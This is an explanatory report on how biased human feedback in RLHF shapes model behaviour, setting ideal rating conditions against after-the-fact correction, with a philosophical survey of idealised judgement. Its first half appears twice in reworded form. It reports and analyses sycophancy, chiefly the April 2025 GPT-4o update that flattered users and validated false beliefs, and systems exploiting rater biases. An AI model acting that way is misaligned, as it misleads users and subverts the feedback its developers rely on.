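# Gathering human feedback under ideal conditions or correcting its biases afterwards

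## How human judgements train AI systems and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. People judge worse when they are rushed, tired, misinformed or asked badly designed questions. Developers can try to prevent the resulting errors by giving people conditions in which they judge well, or they can collect ordinary judgements and remove the biases afterwards by calculation. Choosing between these remedies requires some knowledge of how judgements affect a system's behaviour.

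### From a label to a change in behaviour

A rater is a person who judges the outputs of an AI system, usually for pay, and a label is one recorded judgement. Most labels record which of two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) the rater prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated the answers of many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. It was correct and also many times longer, and the label does not record which of these facts influenced the rater.

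In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers collect human preferences because comparing two poems is easier than writing a good one, and because no program can check which poem is better. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers often train models directly on that check. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained this way still use large amounts of RLHF. Developers get most of their labels from outside vendors. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches wasted while buyer and vendor settle what the raters should do. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but almost all developers then record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

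During training a system produces far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The rationality parameter, β, is how closely raters' choices are assumed to follow their real preferences. If A scores 1 higher than B, raters choose A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, they choose at random.

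To train the reward model, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. If raters chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. Doubling β while halving the scores also changes no prediction, which is why Liu and colleagues can leave β out of their version.

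A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, using features of the text. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are learned from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. Any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer gets a positive weight, whether or not it has anything to do with quality, and this is how errors in the labels enter the training.

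In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty of strength λ keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer with score r is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ). If one answer scores higher than another by Δ, training therefore multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(Δ/λ), which grows as the penalty weakens.

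### Noise, bias and amplification

Noise is error that averages out over many labels. Bias is error in a shared direction, which does not average out.

Human judgements are noisy. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be difference of opinion. Where it is random error, more labels help. If two answers are equally good, the share of raters choosing A is typically within about 5 percentage points of 50% after 100 independent labels, and within half a point after 10,000.

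If something pushes raters towards A, so that the long-run share choosing A is 53% instead of 50%, collecting 10,000 labels gives a very precise estimate of the wrong number. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) follows such an error through the whole process. The paper's hypothesis is that rater state, the rater's temporary condition while judging, can bias labels. It uses illustrative numbers and includes no measurements of raters. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in a condition that raises their preference for A by 15 points, the average rises by 3 points, however many labels there are. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a move from 50% to 53% opens a gap of 0.12 between the scores of two answers that deserve the same score.

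The last stage of training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 1 this factor is only 1.13. With λ = 0.1 it is 3.3, so a model that used to produce the two answers equally often now produces A about 77% of the time when it produces either. A bias of three percentage points in the labels has become a bias of 27 points in the model's behaviour. This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the labels exactly and that training reaches its ideal end point, and neither is true of real training. Still, a bias that looks negligible in the labels may not be negligible in the finished system.

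### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which in the research literature means endorsing a user's beliefs even when they are false.

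OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

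OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user signals, a decision it later called wrong. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it measured how much users liked the model, the same thing that had made the model sycophantic.

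The case differs from the textbook process because a thumb is a user's verdict on a single answer, whereas a label usually compares two. OpenAI also did not publish a measurement of how much each change contributed. For the pairwise process, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training raises the rate of a behaviour exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give, that behaviour is associated with higher reward (more precisely, with the exponential weight that the reward produces). Under light training, this means that answers agreeing with the user's false belief must score higher on average than answers correcting it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters produce such a gap if they lean towards agreement when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. This lean depends on the margins as well as the number of wins,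 because a few heavy losses for the agreeing answers can outweigh many narrow wins.

To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic answers, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on those where correcting answers did.

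So optimisation reinforces whatever the reward favours, and on most of these prompts it favoured the truth. The experiment does not show how much of the reward's preference came from raters. A reward model may also favour the agreeing answer because it cannot identify the correct one, and better human judgement would do less to fix this.

### Two remedies for one hurried rater

One remedy is to collect judgements under idealised conditions, where people have enough time, rest and information, and a clear question, so that they judge well. The other is correction afterwards, which filters, reweights or adjusts labels to remove the effect of a bias. In this report, "ordinary labels" are those collected under usual working conditions, and "careful labels" are those collected under idealised conditions.

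Suppose a hypothetical rater prefers longer answers when hurried. Answer B is better than answer A by 1 point, but A is 300 words longer. Given enough time, the rater chooses B in 73% of comparisons. When hurried, the rater scores A 1.2 points higher because of its length, which puts A ahead by 0.2, and chooses A in 55% of comparisons. A reward model trained on a thousand of these hurried labels ranks A above B.

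To idealise the conditions, the developer gives the rater more time. If hurry was the only reason the rater favoured longer answers, the rater goes back to choosing B 73% of the time, and the reward model learns the right gap. To correct the bias afterwards, the developer leaves the rater hurried and collects labels on other pairs, where the two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer. Hurried raters choose the longer answer 77% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.2 in the formula. Subtracting 1.2 from A's lead of 0.2 puts B ahead by 1.

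Both approaches give the same number here because the main assumption behind each one holds in the example. More time helps only if a shortage of time caused the error. Subtracting the bias requires pairs of equal quality, and someone has to judge that they are equal.

Longer answers do tend to get higher ratings in real data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 rated answers from PRISM. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100, the strongest association of any feature they measured. The survey where participants stated their priorities did not include length.

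Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length experimentally in *JudgmentBench*. Practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written at different levels of quality, and the better piece was nearly always the longer one. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker piece to make it the longer one, and the lawyers' preference for the better piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If this reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, the effect of length is half of the drop, or 13.3 points, and the lawyers would prefer the better piece 57% of the time at equal length. Yang and colleagues warn that this calculation cannot separate bias from substance, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis. In their original data, a larger difference in length did not bring a clearly larger preference, which counts against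 subtracting a fixed amount per word as my invented example did.

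## How human judgements train AI systems and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models such as those behind chatbots, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. People judge worse when they lack time, rest or information, or when the question is unclear. To deal with the resulting errors, developers can give people conditions in which they judge well, or they can collect ordinary judgements and remove the biases afterwards by calculation. Choosing between these remedies requires some understanding of how judgements shape a system's behaviour.

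### From a label to a change in behaviour

A rater is a person, usually paid, who judges the outputs of an AI system, and a label is one recorded judgement. Most labels record which of two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) the rater prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated the answers of many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. It was both correct and many times longer, and the label doesn't record which of these led the rater to prefer it.

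In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers collect preferences because comparing two poems is easier than writing a good one, and because no program can check which is better. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers often train against the check directly. The resulting reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many labels come from outside vendors. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches wasted while buyer and vendor settle what the raters should do. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but almost every developer then reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected".

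During training a system produces far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter, β, is how closely the developer assumes raters' choices follow their real preferences. If A scores 1 higher than B, raters choose A 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and 50% when β is 0.

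To train the reward model, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. If raters chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Doubling β while halving the scores also leaves the predictions unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues can omit β from their version.

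A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, using features of the text. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the weights come from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. Errors in the labels enter training at this step, because any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer can get a positive weight, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

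In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty of strength λ keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer with score r is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ). A difference in score therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one, by a factor that grows as the penalty weakens.

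### Noise, bias and amplification

Noise is error that averages out over many labels. Bias is error in a shared direction, which does not average out.

Human judgements are noisy. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three raters judge each of 1,000 pairs of answers. Agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the new raters matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion. Where it is random error, more labels help. If two answers are equally good, the share of raters choosing A typically falls within about 5 percentage points of 50% after 100 independent labels, and within about 0.5 points after 10,000.

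Now suppose that something pushes raters towards A, so that the long-run share is 53%. Collecting 10,000 labels then gives a very precise estimate of the wrong number. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) follows such an error through the whole process when it comes from rater state, the rater's temporary condition while judging. The paper offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and no measurements of raters. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in a condition that raises their preference for A by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, however many labels there are. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a move from 50% to 53% produces a difference of 0.12 between the scores of two answers that should score the same.

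The last stage of training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 1 the factor is only 1.13. With λ = 0.1 it is 3.3, so a model that used to produce the two answers equally often now produces A about 77% of the time when it produces either. A bias of three percentage points in the labels has become a bias of 27 points in the model's behaviour. This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the labels exactly and that training reaches its ideal end point, and real training only approximates both. Still, a bias that looks negligible in the labels can matter in the finished system.

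### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which in the research literature mostly means endorsing a user's beliefs even when they are false.

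OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the clicks probably amplified the effect because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

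OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before the launch, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user signals, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured how much users liked the model, the same signal that had helped cause the problem.

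A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, whereas a label usually compares two, so the case does not exactly match the textbook process. OpenAI also did not publish a measurement of how much each change contributed. For the pairwise process, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential weight that the reward produces. Under light training, the condition is simply that answers agreeing with the user's false belief score higher on average than answers correcting it. Raters produce this gap if they lean towards agreement when they compare the two kinds of answer. Counting wins is not enough to show which way they lean, because a few overwhelming defeats for the agreeing answers can outweigh many narrow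 victories.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average and fell on those where correcting answers did.

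Optimisation therefore pushes a model towards whatever the reward favours, and on most of these prompts the reward favoured the truthful answer. The experiment does not show how much of the reward's preference came from raters. A reward model may also favour the agreeing answer because it cannot identify the correct one, and better human judgement would help less with that fault.

### Two remedies for one hurried rater

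One way to reduce errors in human judgements is to gather them under idealised conditions, where people have enough time, rest and information and a clear question, so that they judge well. Another is correction afterwards, which means filtering, reweighting or adjusting labels to remove the effect of a bias. Ordinary labels are those gathered under usual working conditions, and careful labels are those gathered under idealised conditions.

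A hypothetical rater prefers longer answers when hurried. Answer B scores 1 point higher than answer A on quality, but A is 300 words longer. With enough time, the rater chooses B in 73% of comparisons. When the rater is hurried, the extra length adds 1.2 points to A's apparent score, so A leads by 0.2 and the rater chooses it in 55% of comparisons. A reward model trained on a thousand of these hurried labels ranks the worse answer first.

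Under idealised conditions, the developer gives the rater more time. If hurry was the only cause of the preference for longer answers, the rater goes back to choosing B 73% of the time, and the reward model learns the right gap. With correction, the rater stays hurried, and the developer collects labels on other pairs in which the two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer. Hurried raters choose the longer answer 77% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.2 in the formula. Subtracting 1.2 from A's lead of 0.2 puts B ahead by 1.

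Both methods give the same number in this example because it assumes that each method's main condition holds. Giving judges more time helps only if a lack of time caused the error. Subtracting the bias afterwards requires pairs whose two items are equal in quality, and someone has to judge that they are equal.

Raters do strongly favour longer answers in real data, though the studies that measured this did not test whether hurry was the cause. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 rated answers from PRISM. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100, the strongest association of any feature measured. The survey of participants' stated priorities did not mention length.

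In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026), practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better piece was nearly always longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers regenerated the weaker piece in 300 of these comparisons so that it became the longer one. The lawyers' preference for the better piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If reversing the lengths reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else, length accounts for half of the drop, 13.3 points, and the better piece would win 57% of the time at equal length. Yang and colleagues warn that this calculation cannot separate bias from substance, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis. In their original data, a larger difference in length also did not bring a clearly larger preference, which is evidence against correcting for length by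 subtracting a fixed amount per word.

A developer who looks only at averages can miss a bias towards longer answers. In the preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Those raters may have cared little about length, or the longer answers may have been weaker in other ways that nearly cancelled out a preference for length.

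Subtracting a bias can also go wrong after the bias has been estimated. *One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that an older reward model gives verbose answers extra reward, while some of the newest overcorrect and penalise them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small language model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Giving raters extra time does not ensure that they read the whole answer. The raters whom de Langis and colleagues observed often decided before reaching the end.

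Correction takes three forms:

- Filtering removes suspect labels. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), the researchers excluded any participant who failed a question with a known answer. For the hurried rater, a developer might delete every label that took only a few seconds. But speed is an ambiguous sign: de Langis and colleagues note that a rater who reads little may be careless or may face an easy choice.
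- Reweighting keeps the labels and counts some more than others, for instance giving hurried labels half weight. *ResponseRank* (2025) comes close to this, with response time, agreement between raters or stated strength as evidence of how strong a preference is.
- Adjusting changes the scores by the estimated size of the bias, like the subtraction of 1.2 above. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind for agreement with false beliefs.

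Filtering and reweighting both need some labels to be better than others. If every rater hurries equally, neither helps much, and only adjusting can remove the bias the raters share.

### The decisions a designer faces

The designer of a feedback process has to settle the following matters, in roughly this order.

1. Whose judgement to aim for. The pull of length is a bias only against some standard, such as what the same person would choose with more time. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Part of the pull is therefore a real preference, which a uniform subtraction would erase.
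2. What to do when one person judges differently in different states and neither judgement is plainly a mistake.
3. Whether the labels contain a shared distortion, and how large it is. Agreement between raters cannot settle this, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.
4. Which conditions to improve: the rater's time and rest, or the information, the wording of the question and the help on offer.
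5. Which biases to remove by calculation, and which other traits of the trained system to check afterwards, as the overconfidence in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows.
6. How to divide the budget between a small number of careful labels and a larger number of ordinary ones.
7. What the designer may do to a person to obtain a better answer. A longer deadline raises few objections. Deliberately changing a rater's mood raises more, and the answer can rule out an improvement that would otherwise have worked.

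## Deciding whose judgement to aim for: the person as they are or under better conditions

A hurried rater's preference for long answers is an error only relative to some better judgement. Giving raters more time assumes that their unhurried judgement is better, and correcting for length afterwards requires deciding how much of the preference is error. A developer can aim for the judgement the person gives, that judgement minus its known errors, or the judgement the person would give under ideal conditions.

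These standards can give different numbers for the same rater. The hurried rater of the previous section put answer A ahead by 0.2, because its extra length outweighed answer B's lead of 1 point in quality. Suppose that the same rater, given enough time, would still like length somewhat, and A's extra length would add 0.5 to its score. A developer who accepts the hurried judgement will train the reward model to put A ahead by 0.2. One who treats the whole effect of length as an error will train it to put B ahead by 1, and one who aims for the unhurried judgement will train it to put B ahead by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B should win 45%, 73% or 62% of comparisons, respectively.

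### The judgement as given

RLHF adopts this standard by default, since developers fit the reward model to raters' choices. There is a safety argument for keeping it. A system that learned biased human values would still have recognisably human ones. That might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and it would give people time to work out what they value on reflection, or to build systems that help them do so. The biases in ordinary labels would then be a real problem, but a tolerable one for now.

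How long "for now" lasts depends on what the system can do. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected the problem to grow as systems advance, because an advanced system may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways people do not notice. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the system learns only from human verdicts, it may have no standard of truth apart from the answers people call best, and training will then favour answers that exploit raters' biases. In the earlier calculation, a 3-point bias in the labels became a 27-point bias in behaviour, which suggests how much hard optimisation could amplify such biases. The safety argument also offers little to a developer who mainly wants good answers.

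Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, reject observed behaviour as a target for training. They draw on survey research, where people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them and to pick the first or last item on a list. People who decline to take part also often differ from those who accept. Larger samples do not reduce these distortions. Rodemann and colleagues propose that developers start from explicit axioms instead, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at acting on them. As a motivating example they cite PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations, in which participants' preferences during conversations differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey.

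That departure does not show which of the two was mistaken. Length did not appear in the survey, though some participants had a real preference about it, so a list of stated principles can leave out things people care about. People may also write the principles in a hurry or with time to think, and the developer has to decide which version to trust.

### The judgement minus known errors

This standard suits a developer who plans to correct labels afterwards. Psychologists have catalogued many errors of judgement, such as framing effects (answers that change with the wording of a question) and anchoring (estimates that move towards a number mentioned beforehand). The developer could model each error and remove it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that such a list can include only the biases psychologists have found so far. If the list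 misses a bias, the model will treat the effects of that bias as something people want.

A developer might instead have the model learn the biases together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that choices alone cannot determine both. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why, because its predictions depend only on β multiplied by the gap between the scores. A rater whose β is 1, for whom A is better by 1 point, makes the same choices as a rater whose β is −1, for whom A is worse by 1 point. The second rater usually chooses the opposite of what they want. Almost nobody behaves this way, but no number of choices could rule it out, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out either.

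The same difficulty arises in the more ordinary case of the hurried rater. A mistaken bias towards longer responses would lead to the same choices as an equally strong real preference for them. Some errors can be checked, such as the wrong name for the South African president, but no reference work can settle questions of tone, tact or length. Calling the rater's choice on those questions an error is a claim about how the rater would judge under better conditions.

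### Philosophers' versions of a better position

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines all the consequences, has no personal stake or special attachments, judges consistently, and is otherwise an ordinary human being. Because the observer is the same for everyone, Firth's proposal suits moral questions better than questions like which of two poems a particular reader would prefer.

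John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), started from the judgements of actual people but set aside those they made with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain or lose by the answer. He called the rest considered judgements. For a judgement to count, the person must also have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. The person then adjusts these judgements and general principles to one another until they agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Rawls's conditions for considered judgements are easy to apply to raters. For example, a rater whose bonus depends on matching the majority stands to gain from a particular answer.

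Other philosophers have objected to the filter on confidence. One of their cases is a person with far-right commitments who still feels an uncertain pull towards equality and liberty. If this person discards every hesitant judgement, only the extreme ones remain. A developer who deletes labels that raters gave hesitantly may likewise delete the raters' second thoughts. Calm, informed and disinterested people can also be confidently wrong, so the filter does not guarantee a good judgement.

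Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposed a test of whether a desire is rational. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, and the desires that survive or emerge are rational. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. He wanted only the facts to change a person's desires, so he excluded the influence of rewards, loaded language, other people's prestige and artificially induced states such as relaxation.

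On Peter Railton's full-information account, published in 1986, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want the actual person to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that the cause is dehydration, which milk would make worse. A Lonnie who knew this would advise drinking clear fluids. The advice has to concern the actual person's situation, because the ill Lonnie may need a doctor and a guidebook, while a fully informed Lonnie would need neither.

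Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to AI, proposing it as the goal of a superintelligent system. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but go against what Yudkowsky calls his volition. He proposed that, for humanity as a whole, the system should act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes converge. Yudkowsky also distinguished extrapolations by how far they depart from the actual person. A short-distance conclusion is one the person would readily accept after an explanation, as Fred would about the boxes. At medium distance, the person would first need long education and argument, and at long distance, the conclusion would be incomprehensible to them.

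Irving and Askell used the same idea to define what it means to align an AI system with a person. They listed reasons why people answer questions about their values badly, including bias, missing expertise and limited capacity to think a problem through. A system is aligned, in their definition, if it gives the answer the person would give with help in avoiding these biases, access to all the world's knowledge and as long as they like to think. They doubted that this definition is precise, because moral judgement comes from a messy combination of many areas of the brain and there may be no rational agent underneath the errors.

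### Modest and full idealisation

Within weeks, a developer could make sure that a group of raters met Rawls's conditions of being rested, calm, adequately informed and without a stake in the answer. The developer could also give them enough time and a clear question. This is modest idealisation, which can be tried in practice. Full idealisation, as with Firth's observer, Railton's adviser or Irving and Askell's person with unlimited time, can only be imagined. Brandt's procedure lies between the two, since a person can rehearse many relevant facts but not all of them.

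Rawls faced this division in his own method. In its pure form, reflective equilibrium requires a person to consider every principle that might fit their judgements, and all the arguments for each. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this state, so he instead compared his theory with a few familiar rivals. He said this brought him closer to the ideal without achieving it.

If the standard is modest, careful labels are direct samples of it, so a developer can collect some and measure how far corrected ordinary labels fall short of them. Nobody can collect a label from a fully informed version of the rater, so neither remedy can be checked against that standard. Giving a rater more information also doesn't always bring them closer to the fully informed verdict. A rater who learns that an answer cites six sources, but not that four of them do not exist, may end up further from that verdict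 than a rater who knew neither fact.

### Whether one person could take in everything

Several philosophers have argued that a fully informed self could not serve as the judge. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable because the informed self must compare the lives open to a person, and for this it needs to know what each would be like from the inside. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, its memories will change what the later lives are like. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which nobody can experience as a first kiss after many others. If it instead forgets each life before starting the next, it can experience each one without memories of the others, but its verdicts will then rest on different knowledge, and some further procedure has to reconcile them.

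Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating some lives may require particular traits and concerns. A judge who could appreciate all of these lives would be so unlike the original person that it is unclear why the judge's advice should count. David Velleman had raised a different problem in a 1988 reply to Brandt. The same facts can be presented in many words, pictures and orders, each of which may move a person differently, and no one presentation is simply the facts themselves.

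Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* collects the main replies to Sobel and Rosati. Stephen Campbell suggested that the judge could compare lives in pairs and settle ties with a points system. The ranking would be rough, like a ranking of ice-cream flavours, but accurate enough to use. Anton Tupa argued that a judge could assess a life from knowledge about it, without adopting the outlook of the person living it. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, and that any moral theory would fail this requirement because a computer scientist can always construct a question that no procedure can answer. Mark Murphy observed in 1999 that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape the objection altogether.

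A rater comparing two answers is in Murphy's position. The rater has to read both answers, which one person can do, and doesn't have to compare lives. Sobel's problem with memory remains in a small form, because the answer a rater reads first affects how they see the second, but a developer can vary the order and average over it. Velleman's objection applies fully to raters, because anyone who shows them facts about a medicine has to choose between writing that 90 patients in 100 recover and writing that 10 in 100 do not.

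### Why the better-informed self should have authority

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) begins with the example of a watch. Anyone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep the watch's battery charged, because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right and a fresh battery would not improve it. Enoch was criticizing theories on which a person's desires make things good for them. If desires do not track an independent fact about what is good, it is unclear what makes informed desires better than the person's actual ones.

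Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a dilemma. Theories that give authority to a person's actual desires are simple to justify but have plainly wrong results, since a person may long for a marriage that would make them miserable. Theories that give authority to informed desires have more plausible results, but their defenders seem to need a right answer that exists independently of those desires, and they deny that there is one. Enoch argued that fitting the plausible results does not in itself justify a theory, because many different theories could fit them. He objected less to theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and allowed that they might justify idealising by appealing to how people already reason about their choices.

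Sobel, who had attacked full information in 1994, defended idealisation on this point. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the taster cleanses their palate, comes equally hungry to each flavour and tries the flavours in varying order. The designer of the test doesn't need to know which flavour the taster should prefer. The precautions show the taster what each flavour is like, which is a matter of fact. Similarly, someone who wants an option under a false idea of it does not, in one sense, want that option at all. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

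Much of what raters judge falls outside this dispute. Whether a program runs or a date is correct does not depend on anyone's desires, so giving raters more time and better information is justified. On questions of taste and value, Sobel's view supports any condition that shows raters what the answers are like, such as time to read both to the end or a chance to check the sources. It gives weaker support to conditions that change what a rater likes even when the rater already knows what both answers are like. Sobel's tasters should be equally hungry for every flavour, but the test doesn't specify how hungry. Whether a rater should be rested or tired is a similar question, and the right answer may differ between a legal memo and a bedtime story.

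Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid some of this by asking raters a different question. They argue that preferences change, conflict across contexts and are often constructed as people choose, which makes them a poor target for a general-purpose system. They propose standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. A lawyer can then judge whether a memo is competent without consulting their own desires. However, they want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on these standards, and people may be badly informed or exhausted when they negotiate, so the negotiation itself still needs a standard of good judgement.

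### Which improvements count

Even if the judgement of a better-placed version of a person has authority, someone has to decide which version that is. Carlsmith had treated idealised values as a best guess about what grounds value before setting out the problems in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Carlsmith gives eight examples of people who seem to be wrong about their own values. Only one is a simple factual mistake, in which a man wants his puppy to be happy but does not know that it is an unconscious robot. The others involve weakness of will, conflicting intuitions or desires that a person disowns, and settling these cases means favouring some of the person's attitudes over others.

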